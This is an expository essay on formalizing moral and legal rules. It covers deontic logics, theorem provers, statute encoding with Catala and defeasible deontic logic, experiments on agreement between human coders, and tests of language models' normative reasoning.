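The axiom about similar cases needs an account of similarity. Gensler uses universal properties, which can be described without evaluative words, proper names or words like "I". "A borrower did it" describes a universal property, but "Ann did it" and "It was wrong" don't. A borrower who thinks it is all right to keep her friend's car late must therefore think it would be all right for someone to keep hers in an exactly similar situation, even an imaginary one. She can't object that the car in the imaginary case is her own.

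But the axioms don't determine which universal properties matter morally. "A black person did it" describes a universal property, because it contains no name and no evaluation. A racist who judges actions by the agent's race is consistent as long as he applies the same standard to every case, including imaginary ones in which he is black himself. Most racists would probably fail this test, but one who passes it breaks none of the four axioms. A system that people with very different moral theories can accept has to leave this possibility open. Hardly any moral philosopher would object to the axioms, apart from the one about rationality.

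In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) decide which details of an action are relevant by looking at the agent's own reasons. A thief takes a watch from a shop because he wants something on display and thinks he can get away with taking it. His reasons don't depend on the item being a watch, so his plan should mention only "an item". They use the notation of quantified modal logic to derive a test for each plan. The thief's plan passes only if he can rationally believe that everyone with his reasons could steal and that he could still get away with it. If everyone did, shops would add security, so the plan fails. They give similar formulas for maximizing utility and for respecting other people's plans.

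Kim and colleagues borrow only the notation and define no rules of proof, because in their scheme ethics supplies the test and observation determines whether it is met. To find out whether an ambulance may use its siren on every trip, someone has to learn how drivers would react if all ambulances did so. This division is sensible, and Olson's logic could use it too, since B1 to B3 are claims about how people behave.

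### Three ways to run the formulas

Programmers have excellent theorem provers for ordinary logic, but few for logics of duty. One solution is to translate the moral logic into a language that an existing prover can handle. LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, does this with higher-order logic, in which "all" and "some" can apply to properties as well as things. Each moral formula becomes a property of possible worlds. Op becomes "p is true in every world v that is acceptable from this one", which contains no moral operator. To use a different logic of duty, a programmer changes the definitions and keeps the prover. Isabelle, one of the provers used this way, can also search for counterexamples, which is a good way to catch a collapse like Mally's.

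Olson cites Singh's 2022 formalization of Kant's test. Singh built it on Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional duties and tested it in Isabelle. That logic may be a risky foundation, because Kjos-Hanssen found problems in two other versions of it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead wrote their own prover, which alternates between two kinds of step. In one, it temporarily replaces each statement such as "Ann knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with a single letter and passes the result to an ordinary prover. Since the letter doesn't contain the phrase "the owner of the knife", the ordinary prover can't replace that phrase with another name for the same person. In the other, it applies the special rules for knowledge, intention and duty.

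In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all of them. "Not p" can mean either that p can't be shown to be true or that p can be shown to be false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents the obligation Op as a constraint that rejects any set in which p can't be shown to be true. Because people break obligations, each constraint has a list of conditions that switch it off.

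The paper tests this on the borrowed car with a series of short stories. In one, the borrower falls ill and returns the car at two o'clock, with the battery charge down from 200 to 195. The program reports one failure, that the borrower didn't return the car by noon, and prints its chain of reasons. The battery passes because the rules count a drop of less than five per cent as "the same charge". Someone had to choose that figure, since the phrase doesn't specify one.

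The program's weak point is how it handles breaches. It can report that a borrower was late only if the rules list a reason for the lateness, such as illness. If he was late out of laziness, the solver finds no acceptable set. The same happens when the facts contradict each other, so the user can't tell a broken duty from a typing mistake. Wrecking the car cancels the duty to return it, even if the borrower did it on purpose. The translation also turns O(p → q) and p → Oq into the same constraint, and it doesn't allow one moral operator inside another.

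The third approach is to restrict the language until ordinary logic is enough. The lightweight deontic logic in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* allows duties and prohibitions only about single letters, or about other norms built from them. Conditions can be as complex as you like. To run it, you treat each norm as if it were a letter and add one line for each conditional norm. In the car case, with r for "you return the car by noon", t for "you telephone" and F for "it is forbidden that", it works like this:

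1. Or, F(t|r), O(t|¬r) and ¬r (premises)
2. (F(t|r) & r) → Ft (added line)
3. (O(t|¬r) & ¬r) → Ot (added line)
4. Ot (from 1 and 3)

Line 2 has no effect because r is false. So you ought to phone and also ought to have returned the car, with no contradiction. A program for ordinary propositional logic can do all of this because it operates only on letters.

The same paper adds beliefs and weights. A self-driving car detects an emergency vehicle behind it and can't tell whether there is a cyclist on its right. The penalty is 1 for failing to move right for the emergency vehicle and 2 for moving right when a cyclist is there. If the car assumes the worst, moving might bring a penalty of 2 and staying brings a penalty of 1, so it should stay. If there is no cyclist, moving would have been better. This gap between the choice based on the car's beliefs and the better choice disappears if designers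 write the norms in terms of what the car believes ("Do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist") and its beliefs about the matter are true. Existing software for weighted constraints could then find the best decision, though the paper leaves building such a program and measuring its speed to future work.

### What expressiveness costs

A logic is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer on whether a formula is valid. Decidable logics still differ in how much work the procedure takes, and the more a language can express, the harder the work tends to be:

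| Language | What it adds | Deciding whether a formula can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight deontic logic | Duties about single letters | NP-complete |
| Standard deontic logic | Duties about any combination of letters | PSPACE-complete |
| Lightweight logic with beliefs | What several agents believe | Conjectured to be PSPACE-complete |
| FULL and the language for double effect | "All" and "some", causes, willing or intending | Undecidable |
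| Higher-order logic | "All" and "some" for properties | Undecidable |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Twenty letters have about a million combinations of truth and falsity, and 30 have about a billion. Solvers usually avoid most of this work, so the worst case matters less than it might seem. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. In the lightweight logic, a formula is valid when its negation can't be true, so deciding validity is co-NP-complete, the complement of deciding whether a formula can be true.

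A program can eventually find a proof of a first-order formula if one exists, but because first-order logic is undecidable, it may search forever if none does. Olson's test makes a maxim permissible when no contradiction follows from it, so a program could confirm that Karli's false promise is impermissible but might never confirm that the surgeon's operation is permissible. Two of the conditions for double effect also require the absence of a proof. For small cases like the trolleys, the search ends in about a second. For larger ones, a programmer has to set a time limit and decide whether an unfinished search counts for or against the action.

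The lightweight logic avoids this problem but can express much less. You can't write O(p ∨ q) in it, which blocks Ross's paradox but also means you can't directly state a duty to repair a damaged car or pay for it. You could use one letter for "repair it or pay", but you would have to specify how that letter relates to repairing and to paying.

You also can't forbid a combination of acts. To ban drinking and driving, you could write that driving is forbidden if you drink. That covers the usual case, but it puts the whole prohibition on the driving. If you add the reverse rule to treat both acts alike, someone who does both breaks two rules, and a program that counts violations will count the offence twice.

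The restricted language also loses inheritance. A duty to drive home slowly no longer implies a duty to drive, so the logic won't detect a conflict with a rule against driving. These losses may not matter for a short list of simple rules. But the restricted language leaves out almost everything interesting about a principle like double effect, which depends on how one effect brings about another.

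### What a proof establishes

If a prover works correctly, its proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas express the principle. Several formulas in the published encodings don't match the principles they are meant to express. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's paper, the formula for condition 1 apparently has one negation too many. As printed, an action fails the condition if the program can prove that it is not forbidden. The printed formula for "means" reverses which formulas to keep and which to delete. The reported results fit the explanations in words, so the mistakes are probably only in the printing, but a prover would not have detected them in the program either.

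The facts entered for a story can also fail to match it. In one story in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, a borrower returns the car with its charge unchanged, but the facts entered give the charge as 200 at the start and 150 at the end. The solver has only the numbers, so it works out the consequences of a story in which the charge fell.

Test cases help, as long as people already agree about the answers. The two trolley cases are some evidence that the encoding of double effect is faithful, but the bystander with the bad back would have been a better test, because the encoding gets him wrong. Proving unwelcome consequences also helps expose mistakes. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars, they could prove that the rules let a car facilitate an accident, which nobody had intended.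 Such a mistake is easier to correct before cars on the road follow the rules.

Even a faithful encoding doesn't show that the principle is right. A utilitarian can accept every line of the proof that pushing the man violates the doctrine of double effect and still think that the agent should push him, since one death is better than two. Karli could accept that her maxim fails Kant's test and ask why she should care about it. But given the proof, she can deny that her false promise is impermissible only by rejecting one of the three background facts, one of the rules about willing, or Kant's principle itself. She would have a good case against B3, and another against the rule that makes it impermissible to return Ann's unreturned car.

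## Translating real rules into formal language

Someone who encodes the doctrine of double effect has to choose its exact wording, and nobody has the authority to correct her. Statutes and traffic rules are easier in both respects because a legislature has published the words and a court can settle disagreements about their meaning.

You can also find out what the law requires without deciding whether anyone should obey it. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit group the law with chess and Victorian etiquette, as standards that people can meet or fall short of. They contrast all three with morality, whose standards seem much deeper. If we read O as describing a code, as Hansson does, "it is forbidden to park here" is true whenever a valid rule, even a silly one, prohibits parking.

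Laws have most of the features that make moral rules hard to formalize, such as exceptions, conflicts, vague words and duties that arise when a rule is broken. Methods for handling these features in law should therefore carry over to ethics, along with the difficulties. If trained people can't agree on how to encode a statute, they are unlikely to do better with a moral principle that has no official wording.

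### Laws as programs

In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. The Act suits this treatment because its central rules define who is a citizen instead of telling people what to do, so they need no operator for obligation. One rule concerns people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, when she was born, her father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the country. A programmer could write this as two rules:

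- x is a citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act came into force, y is a parent of x, and y was a citizen when x was born.
- x is a citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act came into force, y is a parent of x, and y was settled in the UK when x was born.

A program can decide mechanically whether Ann is a citizen, even if it first has to work out whether her mother was one. But the Act also requires applicants for naturalization to be of good character, and a program can only ask somebody whether that phrase applies.

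Tax and benefit law contains a lot of arithmetic with exceptions, so it is also well suited to being written as a program. In *Catala* (2021), Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko present a programming language they designed for it. One of their examples is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income, or $500,000 for many couples who file together. In Catala, a programmer can write the lower limit as the general rule and the higher one as an exception, so the code has the same structure as the statute. Merigoux and his colleagues also encoded the French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation.

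An agency's lawyers often turn a statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and its programmers then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute again. If the lawyers misread the law, the programmers are unlikely to notice. Lawyers therefore helped choose Catala's keywords and reviewed its syntax. Its designers don't expect lawyers to write the code, but a lawyer who can read it can compare it with the statute.

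Some governments write the law and the code together. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes how New South Wales drafted its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which sets the conditions for running charity games and similar activities, in one form for people and another for machines. This works best for rules with definite conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators think that only prescriptive rules are easy to code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker.

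Mistakes can be very expensive. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "robodebt", the Australian government's system for matching data and reclaiming welfare payments. Legal errors in the system led the government to wrongly claim hundreds of thousands of debts. The resulting class action settled for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### A solid line on a German road

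Even an authoritative text doesn't always contain the whole rule. Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025), in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms*, illustrate this with a self-driving car in Germany. An object is blocking its lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. No traffic is coming the other way. A programmer who works from the text of the traffic regulations might reason like this:

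1. Drivers who move to the left to pass an obstacle must give way to oncoming vehicles. (rule)
2. Drivers on a road with a solid line must not cross it. (rule)
3. The car is on a road with a solid line. (fact)
4. The car must not cross the line. (from 2 and 3)

These rules therefore require the car to wait behind the object, which is wrong because German courts allow drivers to cross a solid line when passing an obstacle. The regulations don't include this exception, so an encoder has to add it as an express permission that defeats rule 2.

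The exception applies to driving round a parked lorry, which is an obstacle. Driving round a lorry that has only stopped because of the traffic counts as overtaking, for which there is no exception. A formula with the single term "obstacle" leaves out this difference, and the car's sensors may be unable to detect it.

Sasdelli and colleagues first write these rules in ordinary first-order logic, with "must not cross the line" as a single predicate. A theorem prover would treat that predicate as an arbitrary label, so without a further axiom it couldn't infer that a car that crosses the line has broken the rule. Using O with a separate term for crossing avoids this problem, but it doesn't help anyone find the missing exception.

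According to Sasdelli and colleagues, legal scholars tend to prefer broad, vague concepts that stay close to the law. Computer scientists need the concepts tied to definite variables, and engineers need the variables to stand for things a machine can detect. To meet all these needs, people often translate a rule from one formalism to another, and each translation can introduce unnoticed errors. Adding detail can also make checking a manoeuvre exponentially harder.

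Sasdelli and colleagues' remedy is a normal form, a standard layout for legal rules that lawyers and engineers can both follow. It starts with a high-level description and adds detail as needed, with diagrams to help. They intend it to complement formats designed for machines, not to replace them. It should help a lawyer spot a missing exception, if she knows the relevant court decisions.

### Three coders and one Act

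Witt and colleagues tested how similarly different people encode the same law. Their three participants were legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding legislation. They encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 in a version of defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it.

This logic also has a compact notation for duties that follow a breach. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) explain that a ⊗ b means that a is the primary obligation and that b becomes obligatory if someone violates a. In the borrowed-car case, r ⊗ t would mean that you ought to return the car by noon and, if you don't, you ought to phone.

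In the first week, the participants worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. In the second week, they held a two-hour meeting to agree on terms and then encoded three other sections. A term is a basic statement such as "the work is a computer program". Witt and colleagues measured the agreement between two coders by dividing the number of terms they shared by the average number that each had used. If one coder used 40 terms and another used 60, and 10 were the same, the agreement would be 10/50, or 20%. They measured agreement on whole rules in the same way.

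They also measured agreement again after tidying the code by hand. They standardized the spelling and tense of terms, removed words like "the" and repaired rules that wouldn't run. These are the averages for the three pairs of coders:

| | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Shared rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Shared terms after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
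| Shared rules after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on terms made almost no difference to the coders' rules before they were tidied. The 1.01% comes from a single pair of coders, who had about one rule in common. Most rules still differed after the meeting and the tidying.

Part of the explanation is that two rules match only if all their terms do. If coders had an 85% chance of agreeing on each term, they would agree on all six terms of a rule only about 38% of the time. But the coders also made different choices about how to write the rules:

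- They divided the text more or less finely. For research or study, one coder used a single term, while another used eight, such as one for works by people lecturing in a course of study.
- They used different but equivalent forms. "If A or B, then C" can be one rule or two.
- They handled exceptions differently. One provision gives copyright owners the exclusive right to rent out recordings of certain works, but not of computer programs. One coder made "it is not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another gave the right without that condition and added a stronger rule that removes it for computer programs.

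Witt and colleagues call both ways of encoding the exception technically sound, but they can give different answers when nobody has said whether a work is a computer program. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. Under the first encoding, the owner therefore has no right until somebody shows that the work isn't a computer program, while under the second she has the right until somebody shows that it is. The coders had placed the burden of proof on different sides, perhaps without realizing it.

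The experiment is too small to support a general estimate of agreement. The sections also differed between the two weeks, so some of the improvement may have come from easier text rather than the meeting. Still, the three colleagues agreed surprisingly little, given that they had the same training and the same text.

A similar meeting would probably help people who encode moral principles, but it would settle fewer disagreements. They could agree to use the term "harm" and still disagree about whether Dan harmed Ann when he flooded her field just before Eve would have done so. Lawyers can also agree on the term "fair dealing" and disagree about what is fair, but a court can eventually decide.

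### Agreement and accuracy

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a stricter method. Coders build each term from one of five sentence patterns, such as subject-predicate-object. They then look for obligations and permissions, rewrite each provision in "if ... then" form, and translate it into defeasible deontic logic. Two groups of four people tried the method on the sections that Witt and colleagues had used, plus one more. The preprint reports a significant improvement over the earlier experiment.

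The patterns still leave some choice. The preprint gives two ways to turn "the author was a qualified person" into a term, and they produce different names. A more serious worry is that people can agree on a mistake. The Copyright Act defines copyright as an exclusive right to do certain things "unless the contrary intention appears", which presumably means that the word can have a different meaning elsewhere in the Act. In the preprint's sample encoding, a contrary intention instead implies that the work has no copyright at all, and all eight participants would have agreed perfectly if they had copied this rule.

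Comparing the text of two encodings can mislead, because identical encodings may both be wrong and different ones may be equivalent. Comparing what they imply about particular cases is more informative. Cristani and colleagues recommend that coders write down some example cases, decide each one themselves and compare their decisions with the machine's results. Where the two differ, somebody has to recheck the encoding.

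Test cases should catch many unstated assumptions. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a rule against running in a quiet area. A coder may take it for granted that someone in a wheelchair doesn't run, but the program can't use that assumption unless she writes it down. A test case about a wheelchair user would reveal the omission, but she may not think to include one if the assumption seems obvious to her.

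It therefore helps if the right answers come from somebody else. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) does this for the rules on which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, using records of real outcomes under different versions of the law. It notes that earlier projects usually compared their rules with a government's own code, a calculator or other encodings. If the government has misread the law, comparing a program with the government's code will mark the same mistake as correct. Independent records reduce this risk, though officials can make mistakes in those too.

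Morality has no official text to translate, so Alcaraz and colleagues use people's opinions about cases instead. A person lists the reasons for and against each action in a set of cases and states the correct verdicts. A program then searches for weights that reproduce those verdicts and uses them to judge new cases. In one of their examples, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece would like it. If the verdict is that you should keep your promise, the reasons for eating the cake must outweigh the reasons for giving it away, but many different weights meet that condition. More cases narrow the possibilities, but people who disagree about the cases will end up with different weights.

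### Language models as translators

Encoding law by hand is slow. According to anecdotal reports in the preprint on coding methods, a skilled coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day, and many coders burn out. Language models would save a great deal of work if they could do the translation.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) applies large language models to this task and explains why the results are hard to score. Every encoding is an interpretation, so a model's formulas should be compared with the authentic interpretation. Courts provide one only for provisions that have been disputed before them. For the rest, researchers have to compare the model's formulas with those written by human coders. But Witt's coders agreed on so few rules that a model's formula could differ from a coder's and be no worse.

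Checking results instead of formulas avoids part of this problem. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* lists a 2026 project that tested an executable tax program on independently prepared tax returns, and another from the same year that tested Catala code against answers written by researchers. Tax is a favourable case because a tax return ends in a number that people can check.

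A good translator also has to know what follows from words like "must" and "may". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission. The inferences followed eleven patterns, such as "You are not required to attend, so you are permitted not to attend". The models had to say whether each conclusion followed. They did this with no examples, with one worked example of each pattern, and with an instruction to think step by step:

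| Model | No examples | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8% | 94.1% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

A model that always answered "It follows" would have scored 56%. All five models date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The problems with the answer key matter more, because they would affect tests of newer models too.

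Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the inference from obligation to permission only 57% of the time, although it looks like the easiest of the eleven. It always accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording explains some of this apparent inconsistency. In one item, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because having a duty is not the same as having a choice.

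Most people would probably agree with GPT-4o. The answer key uses "permitted" in the philosophers' sense, which is compatible with "required", while "can choose to" implies that you are also free not to. The test used five phrases for permission, including "can choose to". If all five were equally common, this phrase can't account for every failure, but the item is still a bad translation of P.

The answer key also adopts a disputed position on Ross's paradox. It counts "You must pay your taxes, so you must pay your taxes or evade them" as invalid, though it is valid in standard deontic logic. Without examples, GPT-4o's answers matched the key only 40% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B's only 10%, so by the standard logic both models were usually right. With examples, both scored 100%, but one of the examples was Ross's own case about a letter, labelled as invalid, so the improvement shows that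 the models could follow an example and doesn't show that they had become better at logic.

For free choice permission, Ozeki and colleagues report that the models did well on inferences like "You may travel to Japan or France, so you may travel to Japan", which are valid according to the answer key. They did worse on inferences like "You may eat cake, so you may eat cake or cookies", which are invalid according to the key. The detailed results table apparently has these two columns swapped, because its figures contradict both the text and the published examples of errors. If we swap them back, GPT-4o agreed with the key on 90% of the first kind of inference and 57% of the second. Llama 3.3 70B accepted every inference of both kinds. By the argument about tea and robbing a bank, anyone who accepts both patterns without restriction has to conclude that if you may eat cake, you may do anything.

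Some errors don't depend on a disputed answer key. The models did worse when a statement conflicted with common sense, although the logical form was the same. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 94% on sensible statements and 72% on strange ones, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". In a second set of problems, with two premises each, the models often made mistakes like this one:

1. If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. (premise)
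2. Mia is not a first-year student. (premise)
3. Mia is not required to submit assignments. (doesn't follow)

Another rule may require second-year students to submit assignments too. A translator who reads "if" as "only if" would make a rule that imposes a duty on one group also exempt everyone else.

### The word "must"

Models can also mistake a sentence for an obligation because it contains words such as "must" or "ought to". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked six models to judge whether everyday sentences that didn't express obligations were "deontic". The models labelled at most 4% of them deontic. When the researchers added such words to the sentences, this rose to between 54% and 98%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, it rose from 2% to 98%.

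People react to these words too, but less strongly than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding them to everyday sentences raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 for people and from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o.

The wording of the question partly explains these answers. A sentence with "must" in it contains a deontic word, so it is reasonable to call it deontic even if nobody has the duty. But Park and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases.

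The opposite error, missing a duty stated without a word like "must", may matter more for translating law. Park and colleagues also used sentences from a collection about duties. GPT-4o recognized only 6% of these as deontic when they lacked such words, while people gave them an average rating of 3.11 out of 5. Statutes often impose duties this way. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a provision that states only the punishment for causing someone's death, at least twenty-one years in prison. A translator who relied on key words would get that provision wrong, and would also misread "Applicants must be over 18", where "must" states a condition and doesn't oblige anyone to be over 18.

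These models also date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better. Anyone who wants to use a current model as a translator can easily test it by wording some provisions both with and without "must", keeping the meaning the same, and checking whether the formulas change.

### Keeping several readings

A translator who has to produce a single formula must discard every other reading of the sentence. Witt's coders warned users about this by putting an asterisk in the description of any term that needed human interpretation. A more ambitious proposal is to keep several formulas and give each a probability.

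Suppose a library has the rule "No food or drinks in open containers". This could mean that all food is forbidden, along with drinks in open containers (reading A). Or it could mean that food and drinks are both allowed as long as the container is closed (reading B). Suppose also that a program gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. To find the probability that something is forbidden, it adds up the probabilities of the readings that forbid it:

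| Item | Reading A | Reading B | Probability that it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in an open cup | Forbidden | Forbidden | 1 |
| A sandwich in a closed box | Forbidden | Not forbidden | 0.6 |
| Water in a closed bottle | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | 0 |

The program can give definite answers about the coffee and the water without resolving the ambiguity, and ask a librarian about the sandwich. It can also learn from librarians' decisions. Suppose a librarian sees a boxed sandwich and lets it in. If the probability that she would do this is 0.1 under reading A and 0.9 under reading B, the probability of A falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.14.

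Someone has to supply the initial probabilities, and the number of readings grows quickly. A statute with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 readings. The method also fails if the correct reading isn't on the list. Suppose a diabetic visitor urgently needs the juice she has in an open cup. Readings A and B both forbid the juice, so the program assigns probability 1 to its being forbidden, but most librarians would recognize an unwritten exception for emergencies. Because of open texture, nobody can list every such exception in advance, though the program could reserve some probability for unlisted readings.

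### Following the letter of a rule

Someone may also follow the correct formula in a way that defeats the purpose of the rule. For example, a council might limit parking on a street to an hour at a time. A driver might move her car to gain another hour, but she would soon tire of doing so. A company with a fleet of driverless vans could occupy the street all day without breaking the rule by having the vans swap spaces every 59 minutes. The council didn't think to forbid this because it wrote the rule for people, who have limited patience and usually some consideration for their neighbours.

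One objection to giving machines literal rules at all is that rules for people work partly because the people who follow them share unwritten habits and moral attitudes. On this view, most of the value comes from understanding what a rule is for, and writing it as a formula adds little.

One reply is to treat the unwritten terms as part of the rule. Another reading of the parking rule could count all of a company's vans as one vehicle, and the program could give this reading a high probability once it learned that the council wanted to free up spaces. Courts already do something similar in Australia, where, as Witt and colleagues explain, they consider a provision's context and purpose as well as its words, and sometimes depart from the literal meaning. A program could also suggest a new wording to the council and wait for approval, instead of acting on the purpose it has inferred.

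To do this well, the program would have to judge when an action defeats a rule's purpose, which depends on evaluative questions such as whether it is fair for one company to use a whole street. Departing from the rule's wording can also be unfair to the people who have to follow it. A driver who moved her car after 59 minutes would have some grounds to complain that the council's purpose wasn't on the sign.
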